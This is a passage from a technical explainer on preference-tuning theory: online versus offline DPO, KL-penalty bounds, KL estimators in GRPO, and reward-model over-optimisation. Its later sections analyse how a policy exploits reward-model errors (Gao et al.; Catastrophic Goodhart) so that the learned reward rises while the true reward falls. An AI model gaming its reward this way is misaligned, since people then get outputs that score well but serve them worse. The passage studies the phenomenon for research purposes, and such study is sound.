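| Fresh responses are more informative | Their labels come from a reward model that learned only from the original pairs |
| Online training stays closer to the reference model | Both runs used the same loss and $\beta$, and adding a KL penalty to offline DPO doesn't close the gap |
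| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly three times as many prompts barely raised the win rate |
| Explicit reward models make better use of varied data | Online DPO still improved the offline policy when all the pairs came from one model |
| Explicit reward models judge unfamiliar responses better | They do, but they were also more accurate on familiar data, which this doesn't explain |

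The evidence in the first two rows is the weakest. Even if the original pairs contain all the information, a network trained for a limited number of steps may not be able to extract it. Using the same loss and $\beta$ also doesn't impose the same constraint on offline and online DPO. Offline DPO can ignore responses missing from its dataset, as the earlier coverage counterexample showed, while online DPO compares responses that the policy writes.

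The experiment with pairs from one model also points towards fresh sampling. GPT-4o labelled pairs of summaries from the starting model, and Swamy and colleagues trained on them with offline DPO. A round of online DPO from the same starting model used similar summaries but took its labels from the explicit reward model. The two policies were about equally good. The improvement appeared only when the researchers sampled from the policy that offline DPO had trained. This suggests that the explicit reward model is useful mainly because it can label responses that the annotators never saw.

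### A simple reward as a shortcut

Swamy and colleagues favor a sixth explanation, based on the idea that checking a response is often easier than writing one. They illustrate this with a maze, where a reward model only has to learn that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A few examples may be enough for that, but a policy has to know which way to turn at every point in the maze.

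One hypothesis is that a neural network can learn a simple function from fewer examples than a complicated one, even if it could represent both. If so, an explicit reward model will tend to find a simple reward that fits the labels. The second stage of RLHF then computes the best policy for this reward, however complicated that policy is. Two-stage RLHF therefore only considers policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches through all policies.

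Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ be the set of simple rewards and $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ the set of policies that are optimal for them. Swamy and colleagues prove that two-stage RLHF finds the policy in $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ that makes the labels most probable. The proof requires that the policy class can represent the optimum exactly and that the implicit reward of the policy that makes the labels most probable is a simple reward. DPO would find the same policy if it could restrict its search to $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$, but Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to do that without first training a reward model.

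The theorem does not show that networks prefer simple rewards in this way, so Swamy and colleagues looked for evidence in their summarisation task. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which fits the idea that judging summaries is relatively simple.

They also predicted that online training would lose its advantage on tasks where writing is no harder than checking. One such task was to summarise a post in two words, which requires almost no planning. Online DPO raised the offline policy's win rate by at most about 1 point. In another test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary a response reproduces in the right order. A judge would need to know the reference summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement on this test,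 although a second pass of offline DPO brought a little.

Both predictions came true, but there are other possible explanations for the results. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers more of what the policy might write, and fresh responses add less. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has to score summaries without access to the reference. If it can't do this accurately, online training will not help, whether or not simple rewards explain why it helps elsewhere.

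With unlimited labels, the proposed advantage should vanish, because the data would determine the best policy directly. But when Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the dataset, the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points. They take this to mean that even the full dataset is much too small to determine the policy. The gap could also have a cause unrelated to the number of labels.

### Writing good responses and ranking them

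Swamy and colleagues' explanation is compatible with the Hamiltonian-cycle test, in which Razin and colleagues trained an implicit reward that recognised valid routes almost perfectly while its policy produced none. The explanation concerns the quality of the responses that a trained policy writes, whereas Razin and colleagues measured how often the implicit reward ranks two given responses correctly. So if checking is easier than writing, DPO can train a worse policy than online training does, even if its implicit reward ranks responses well.

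The two papers disagree about why implicit rewards are less accurate than explicit ones on held-out pairs. Swamy and colleagues think it is because DPO has to learn the harder task of writing. The Hamiltonian-cycle test shows that the implicit reward can be accurate even when the writing task is hard. Razin and colleagues instead attribute the lower accuracy to the implicit reward's dependence on particular words.

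The value function $V^*$ from the earlier discussion of token scores helps to explain how a policy can rank answers that it can't write. Suppose that a correct answer has a reward of 1, any other answer has a reward of 0, and $\beta=1$. If the reference model would finish a partial answer correctly with probability $p$, then

$$V^*=\log\big(1+(e-1)\,p\big)$$

The value is almost zero when $p$ is one in a billion and 0.62 when $p$ is one half. On a very hard problem, the optimal policy therefore barely changes the first tokens. Nearly all of the implicit reward comes later, once the reference model has a real chance of finishing the answer correctly. Such a policy can rank finished answers without planning them from the beginning, although a policy must plan to usually get the answer right.

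Ranking accuracy also does not reliably predict which policy writes better responses. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the implicit rewards of offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the labelled pairs correctly, while those of online policies ranked slightly less than half correctly, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Even among the offline policies, ranking accuracy correlated little with win rate.

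## How much change does the KL penalty allow?

How much change the KL penalty allows depends on $\beta$, the scale of the rewards, and how likely the new behaviour already was under the reference model. Suppose a behaviour appears in one in a million of the reference model's responses. Raising its frequency to 1% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.08 nats, while raising it to 100% requires at least 13.8 nats, which is a penalty of 1.4 units of reward at $\beta=0.1$.

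### A price or a limit

A true constraint would cap the divergence and maximise reward under the cap. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, sets the two versions side by side. The capped problem is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\Delta$$

The optimal policy under a divergence cap of $\Delta$ is still $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\lambda)$ rescaled to add up to 1, with $\lambda$ set so that the divergence equals $\Delta$. In the three-response example, a cap of 0.32 nats gives the same policy as a penalty with $\beta=1$, and a cap of 0.92 nats gives the same policy as $\beta=0.5$. A cap above 1.61 nats has no effect, because the policy that always gives the best answer has a divergence of 1.61 nats.

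If all the rewards double, $\lambda$ doubles too and the capped policy stays the same, but under a penalty with fixed $\beta$ the policy moves further from the reference model. A developer who retrains the reward model and keeps the old $\beta$ may therefore get a very different divergence.

Mroueh's cap applies to the average divergence over prompts, so a few prompts can account for most of the divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead caps the divergence for each prompt separately, which requires a different $\lambda$ for each.

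### Bounds at the optimum

Yamamoto and Kawahara used the fact that the optimal policy's KL is at most its gain in average reward divided by $\beta$. An exact version takes two lines. At the optimum, the log-ratio of every response is $r/\beta-\log Z$. Average this over the optimal policy's responses, then over the reference model's, and subtract:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]}{\beta}$$

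In the three-response example at $\beta=1$, the reward gain is 0.65 and the two divergences are 0.32 and 0.33. When the policy moves only a little, the two divergences are nearly equal, so the actual KL is about half the bound.

If the rewards for a prompt span a range $R$, the gain in expected reward can't exceed $R$, so the KL is at most $R/\beta$. For $R=5$ and $\beta=0.1$, that limit is 50 nats. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of order $R/\beta$ in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* and use it to justify limiting the range of the reward.

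The range also limits how much likelier any one response can become. The ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is $\exp(r/\beta)/Z$, and $Z$ is at least $\exp(r_{\min}/\beta)$, so

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le\exp(R/\beta)$$

With the same numbers, the factor is $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. The bound also holds for the total probability of a class of responses, such as all those that flatter the user, but it rules out very little there. If a class has a probability of one in a billion under the reference model, a factor of only a billion makes it certain. The bound does limit the probability of one exact long text. If the reference model gives a text a probability of $e^{-300}$, the optimum gives it at most $e^{-250}$.

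The KL penalty can also prevent a change that people want. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral response 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral response at 2. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives the neutral response only 23% of the time, at a KL of 0.07 nats. If the reward model exaggerates the values to 0 and 3, the neutral share rises to 69% and the KL to 1.00 nats.

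With two responses, this is the same as cutting $\beta$ to a third. With more, Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward between 0 and some maximum $B$ gives $B$ to responses above a threshold and 0 to the rest, where the threshold equals the average true reward of the resulting policy. In the three-response example with $B=2$, only C gets the reward, which raises the average true reward at $\beta=1$ from 1.35 to 1.43. But the KL also rises from 0.32 to 0.47 nats, and using the true rewards with $\beta$ at about 0.8 gives 1.49 for the same KL. So on a single prompt, lowering $\beta$ achieves a higher average true reward for the same increase in KL. Wang and colleagues argue for their method because the threshold adapts to each prompt, which a single $\beta$ can't do.

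### What it costs to make a rare behaviour common

Take any class of responses, and let $q$ be its total probability under the reference model and $p$ its probability after tuning. The KL divergence splits into three parts: a part for the shift between the class and everything else, a part for changes within the class, and a part for changes outside it. The last two can't be negative, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

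This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which states that grouping outcomes never increases a divergence. The policy reaches the minimum if it scales the probabilities of all responses in the class by one factor and those of all other responses by another. The table gives the minimum in nats.

| Probability under the reference model | Raised to 1% | To 10% | To 50% | To 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
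| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 2.76 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 1.06 | 6.21 | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 1.75 | 9.67 | 20.7 |

Over a response of 1,000 tokens, 13.8 nats is only 0.014 nats per token. A model's behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average per token is small.

The KL in the first column is so small because it averages the log-ratio over the policy's own responses. Each response that shows the behaviour has a log-ratio of 9.2 nats, but only 1% of responses show it. The reward gap needed is less trivial. At $\beta=0.1$, the class has to score 0.92 higher than the other responses to go from one in a million to 1%. A gap of 1.38 takes it to 50%, and a gap of 1.84 to 99%. The behaviour therefore stays rare if the reward error is below 0.92, but becomes nearly universal if the error is twice that size.

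### Best-of-n and the square-root bound

Best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, gives a sense of scale. Rank the reference model's responses by reward and let $u$ be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 to 1. For a random response, $u$ is uniform. For the best of $n$ it has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the divergence between the two is

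$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 0.64 nats for $n=4$, 1.84 for $n=16$ and 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. Researchers long used it as the exact KL of best-of-$n$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) showed that it is an upper bound. Mroueh extended the proof to more realistic rewards and showed that equality requires, roughly, that no two responses tie.

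Ties can make the bound very loose. Suppose the reward is 1 for the one-in-a-million behaviour and 0 for everything else, with ties broken at random. The best of 10,000 responses then shows the behaviour 1% of the time, and its KL is 0.08 nats, while the bound is 8.2 nats.

Best-of-$n$ nonetheless achieves a high average reward for its KL divergence. In the three-response example, best-of-4 has an average reward of 1.53 at a KL of 0.56 nats, and the best possible policy at that KL reaches 1.55.

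How much reward can a given KL buy? Mroueh's answer depends on how the rewards of the reference model's own responses are spread. Suppose their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then for any $\lambda>0$, a standard inequality gives

$$\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\big)\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

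and choosing the best $\lambda$ turns this into

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\le\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The first nat buys at most 1.41 standard deviations of reward, and doubling the gain takes four times the KL. No training algorithm can do better, because the bound holds for every policy. Mroueh notes that reward gains in earlier experiments did grow roughly with the square root of the KL. (Heavier tails add a term that grows in proportion to the KL, so the limit is weaker.)

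Together with the first bound, this gives a lower and an upper bound on the KL divergence of an optimal policy. If training raised the average reward by 2 with $\sigma=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the KL divergence is between 2 and 20 nats. If the rewards are exactly normally distributed, the KL divergence is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so halving $\beta$ quadruples it.

### What the average hides

The KL divergence of a whole response is a sum over its tokens. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write this chain rule as

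$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

In the version of the three-response example where A is "No" and B and C both begin with "Yes", the choice between "Yes" and "No" contributes 0.22 nats to the KL divergence at $\beta=1$. The choice between B and C has a divergence of 0.12 nats, but the policy begins with "Yes" only 82% of the time, so this choice contributes 0.10. The total is 0.32 nats, as before.

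Because of this weighting, a change in a situation the policy seldom reaches adds almost nothing to the penalty. The policy can behave quite differently after an opening that it writes once in 10,000 responses, since even a local divergence of 20 nats there adds only 0.002 nats to the total. A change at a single early token can also account for all of the allowed divergence and send the response in another direction, even if every later token follows the reference model exactly.

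The KL penalty also averages over the training prompts, so a complete change with a KL of 13.8 nats on 1% of them adds only 0.14 nats to the average. A cap for each prompt would catch such a change. Training also changes the answers to prompts outside the training set, where neither a cap nor a penalty applies.

Fine-tuning can also remove a behaviour with little KL divergence. If the reference model does something with probability $q$, a fine-tuned model that never does it has a divergence of at least $-\log(1-q)$ nats. This minimum is 0.11 nats if the reference model adds a needed warning to 10% of its answers, and 0.69 nats if it adds one to half of them. The reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, would be infinite in both cases.

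### A few tokens carry most of the change

Measurements on reasoning models suggest that the change is concentrated. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models that others had trained from it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The team compared the original and trained models' next-token probabilities at every position in the trained models' solutions to competition mathematics problems. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that can't exceed 0.69 nats.

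The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for the model trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for SimpleRL, which was trained with GRPO. The shifts were largest at the start of a response, where the model chooses its approach, and grew slightly again at the end. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers changed many more positions.

These few positions affect accuracy. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of the original model's tokens with the trained model's choices during generation, accuracy rose towards the trained model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of the original model's tokens into the trained model's solutions brought accuracy back down.

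The KL penalty can't be the general reason for this pattern, because DAPO doesn't use one. A more controlled comparison trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO, under different caps on how much one update may raise a token's probability. With the tighter cap, fewer positions changed, but the largest shifts were larger. So a restriction on training can concentrate the change without shrinking it everywhere. The percentages can't be converted into nats of KL, because the symmetric measure is bounded and a single token's KL is not.

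### Why a small β narrows the optimum

By the log-odds identity, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the small values of $\beta$ now common in reinforcement learning. At $\beta=0.001$, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about $10^{43}$. If a reward model gives two excellent poems 0.9 and 0.8, the optimal policy essentially never writes the second.

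*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum under the KL penalty gives positive probability to every response the reference model can produce, and concludes that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's output. This conclusion is true only in a formal sense, because a response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ is still possible but no user will ever see it.

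An answer checker, by contrast, gives all correct answers the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between any two of them. If the reference model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, however low $\beta$ is. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse too. But the optimal policy's correct answers are exactly as varied as the reference model's, so any loss of variety among them has to come from the training process. The KL divergence also stays modest. If the reference model is right 20% of the time, the divergence can't exceed $\log 5\approx1.61$ nats even at $\beta=0.001$, where the bound $R/\beta$ is 1,000.

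When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, $\beta$ determines which is more likely under the trained policy. In one simulation, the first of two good responses had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the second had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. They should be equally likely at $\beta=0.25/1.90\approx0.13$. The more likely response under the trained policy did change between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$.

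The formula suggests that the reward term causes the collapse, although the paper's title attributes it to KL regularisation. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues this, and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that works only with careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that common outcomes lose their advantage. The policy then produces outcomes in proportion to their reward, and the KL penalty pulls it towards the reference model.

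GX-Chen and colleagues keep the usual objective and adjust the reward. Every response above a quality threshold gets the reward of one chosen good response plus $\beta\log(p/q)$, where $p$ is the reference model's probability of the chosen response and $q$ is its probability of the response being rewarded. For the two solutions with 15-to-1 odds at $\beta=0.1$, the rarer one gets a bonus of $0.1\times\log15\approx0.27$, which makes both equally likely at the optimum. They report better quality and more variety for language models and for models that design molecules.

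### What training code actually penalises

All these bounds assume that training maximises the stated objective. Implementations have to estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses, and some common implementations penalise a different quantity.

Let $\ell=\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a sampled token. Three estimators are in use:

$$\text{K1}=\ell,\qquad \text{K2}=\tfrac12\ell^2,\qquad \text{K3}=\ell+e^{-\ell}-1$$

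K1 and K3 both average to the true KL divergence. K3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample than K1. K2's average differs from the true value, but only slightly when the two models are similar.

Even an estimator that is correct on average can miss a rare behaviour. Suppose tuning has raised a one-in-a-million behaviour to 1% and changed nothing else. The true KL is 0.08 nats, but 53% of 64-response batches contain no example of the behaviour. In those batches, K1 computed on whole responses gives −0.01, and K3 gives 0.00005. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise by calculating the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, instead of using only the sampled token.

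An estimator can also give the wrong gradient. Changing the weights changes both the estimate for each response and the probability of that response under the policy. If the estimator is part of the loss, automatic differentiation captures only the first effect. Tang and Munos show that for K1 this part averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise. For K3 it averages to the gradient of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Although K2 has the wrong average, it gives the right gradient when the response is a single choice, a result *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives.

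GRPO as usually implemented puts K3 in the loss. With the reversed divergence, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\lambda-r(x,y)}$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-response example at $\beta=1$, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.21, 0.22 and 0.57, not far from the intended 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. At $\beta=0.1$ the difference is large. The intended optimum gives the worst answer about 5 times in a billion, and the reversed penalty keeps it at 2.5%.

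For responses of many tokens, even this description is only approximate. A loss computed token by token leaves out how each token affects the divergence at later ones. Tang and Munos show that with K3, the resulting gradient isn't that of any standard divergence between whole responses.

The older practice in RLHF is to subtract the KL estimate from the reward and treat it as a fixed number, which gives the correct gradient with K1. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems with four combinations.

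| Estimator | Placed in | What it penalises on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | The intended KL | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | The intended KL plus a spurious term | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | The reversed KL, token by token | Stable |

K1 in the reward also gave better models than K3 in the loss. At $\beta=0.05$, Qwen's relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training subject. Llama's were 16% and 4%. But the two penalties may not be equally strong at the same $\beta$, and lowering $\beta$ raised scores in both set-ups, so part of K1's advantage could come from applying a weaker penalty rather than a more accurate one.

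Large training runs often use responses generated by a slightly older copy of the policy. Each estimate must then be weighted by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the older copy's. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's KL term omits this weight. None of the four combinations in the table gives the correct gradient here. In runs by Shah and colleagues that became unstable without a penalty, either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss still kept training stable.

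## Does the KL penalty protect against a wrong reward?

The KL penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward if the reward model's errors are moderate across the responses the reference model can produce. It can fail if the errors are enormous on rare responses. In the best-known experiment that tracked the true reward during training, a penalty made the policy stop earlier but did not increase its true reward at the same KL divergence.

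### The case for staying close

A reward model learns from labelled responses, which often come from the reference model or a similar one, so its scores are most reliable for responses of that kind. As the policy moves away from the reference model, its responses become less like the labelled ones, and training favors those that the reward model overrates. A KL penalty should keep the policy where the scores are still accurate.

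We can put numbers on this argument. Let the error be $e=r_\phi-r^*$, the learned reward minus the true one. Suppose that over the reference model's responses, the tails of the error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The square-root bound on reward gains holds for any score, so it also holds for the error:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e]\le s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

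With $s=0.5$, moving 2 nats from the reference model can raise the average error by at most 1. If $\pi$ is the exact optimum for the learned reward, its learned reward has also risen by at least $\beta$ times the KL, by the earlier bound. Subtracting the largest possible rise in the error gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^*]\;\ge\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}-s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}\;\ge\;-\frac{s^2}{2\beta}$$

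At $\beta=1$ and $s=0.5$, the average true reward can't fall by more than 0.125. At $\beta=0.1$ with the same $s$, it can fall by up to 1.25. So the penalty gives some protection, which weakens as $\beta$ falls and disappears if the errors have heavier tails than assumed.

### Over-optimisation with a known true reward

Measuring the true reward throughout training would take a huge number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a policy against each smaller model, using either best-of-$n$ sampling or PPO, and took the gold model's score as the true reward. Nearly all the PPO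 runs had no KL penalty.

The true reward first rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the gain in true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and falls to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, a KL of about 10 nats.

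Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the true reward peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL. Improving the policy took far more KL with reinforcement learning than with best-of-$n$, and so did over-optimising it. No single KL limit is therefore safe for every reward model and training method.

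Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by training a policy with several values of its coefficient. The true reward followed the same curve as a function of KL divergence in every run. A stronger penalty only made the policy stop sooner on that curve, an effect they describe as "akin to early stopping". At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the learned reward but not the true reward, so the gap between them grew. This fits the mathematics, because the penalised optimum has the highest *learned* reward of all policies at its KL divergence from the reference model, but not necessarily the highest true reward.

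Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO limits each update, which also slows the drift from the starting model. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they don't know why.

A penalty that works like early stopping is still useful if it stops training near the peak of the true reward. But finding the right $\beta$ requires measuring that reward, and anyone who can measure it could stop the run without a penalty. The penalty can have other benefits. For example, Shah and colleagues found that it made training on slightly outdated responses more stable.

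### Why the true reward falls

Random noise in the reward model would not be enough to make the true reward fall. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting responses that score one point higher then raises the expected true reward by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of learned reward brings half a point of true reward. This effect makes the gains smaller but never negative, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better from data in which this is true, then apply the rule to answers so long that it no longer holds.

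New labels on the current policy's responses address this directly. If the same curve applied afresh in each of $k$ rounds of labelling and training, and each round covered a distance of $d/k$, the total gain would be

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

The new labels would add $b\,d\log k$ to the true reward at the same total distance. Gao and colleagues derived this from simplifying assumptions and did not test it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier work often takes the reward model as given. It instead treats the amount of preference data and the permitted divergence as two separate budgets.

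The synthetic design also leaves out errors in the labels themselves. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, but human labels can differ from what people want, for instance when a labeler prefers an answer that only looks right. A policy trained on human labels could therefore go wrong even if its reward model predicted those labels perfectly.

### The same pattern in direct training

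DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results can also get worse as the policy moves away from the reference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of $\beta$. SLiC is a related method whose loss is zero once the implicit reward gap reaches a fixed margin. They measured true reward by having GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

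For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. With a low $\beta$, most runs of the largest model performed best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, then got worse as the KL kept growing. So over-optimisation doesn't require repeating examples. Rafailov and colleagues found similar trends with Gemma 2 2B and on Anthropic's dialogue data.

The reinforcement-learning formula, with win rate in place of the gold score, fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-$n$, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The results are therefore clearer evidence that win rate rises and then falls as the KL grows than that the curve has a logarithmic term.

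The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference model at the same $\beta$ and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none with IPO. In DPO, the same network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. These results are therefore consistent with the earlier findings that policy size hardly matters and that larger reward models reduce over-optimisation.

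Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a response predicted its log-ratio better in smaller models and in models with a tighter KL constraint. They measured this on responses that the trained models wrote to new prompts. They suggest that a policy with little room to change relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred responses from rejected ones. Adding a length penalty changed how the win rate depended on KL, but over-optimisation remained and may have become worse.

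They attribute the problem to the DPO loss, which leaves the probability of responses outside the dataset largely undetermined. If so, a penalty that measures the KL on fresh responses should help more in direct training than it did in the PPO experiments. The earlier results for HyPO, which adds such a penalty to DPO, suggest this. Early stopping is harder to apply in direct training, because neither the DPO loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy was strongly related to win rate.

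### Rare responses with enormous errors

The guarantee at the start of this section assumed that very large errors are extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that without this assumption, a policy can have an arbitrarily high learned reward at a KL divergence close to zero, but a true reward no better than the reference model's.

Their proof concerns *heavy-tailed* rewards, for which the probability of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. Take all responses that score above a high threshold $t$, and raise their total probability to $c/t$ for some constant $c$. Their scores are at least $t$, so they add about $c$ or more to the average learned reward. The KL divergence is roughly

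$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(r_\phi>t)}$$

For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the product goes to zero as $t$ rises. Suppose that $P(r_\phi>t)=t^{-3}$ for every $t$ above 1. The average score above a threshold $t$ is then $1.5t$. With $c=10$, the numbers are as follows.

| Threshold | Reference probability of exceeding it | Policy's probability | KL (nats) | Rise in learned reward |
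|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 0.15 | 15 |
| 100,000 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 15 |
| 10 million | $10^{-21}$ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 15 |

In the last row, 999,999 in a million responses are the same as before, so the true reward is practically unchanged unless the remaining responses are extraordinarily good or bad. A large enough $c$ makes the learned reward arbitrarily high. By contrast, if the tail were exponential, with $P(r_\phi>t)=e^{-t}$, a rise of 10 in the learned reward at a threshold of 1,000 would require a KL divergence of 9.9 nats.

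The same problem appears in the formula for the optimal policy, where a heavy-tailed reward makes the partition function $Z(x)$ infinite for every $\beta$, so the penalised objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues point out that policies with tiny KL are only one of many families that score well, so their theorem doesn't predict which policy training would find. They think such policies are a greater danger when developers hold the KL at a fixed value or when the benefit from the average reward levels off. A reward with an upper limit prevents the failure, but a limit can introduce its own error. For example, if a stock-trading system's reward ignores everything beyond a certain gain or loss, the system has no reason to avoid ruinous losses.

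### Light tails and independent errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the true reward and the error are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. (For an optimum to exist at every $\beta$, the tails have to fall faster than any exponential, as those of a normal distribution do.)

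The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by $\exp(r^*/\beta)\exp(e/\beta)$, up to normalization. If the error $e$ is independent of the true reward $r^*$, the second factor doesn't affect how the true reward is distributed. The policy then has exactly the same average true reward as it would with a perfect reward model at the same $\beta$, although selecting for the error adds to the KL divergence.

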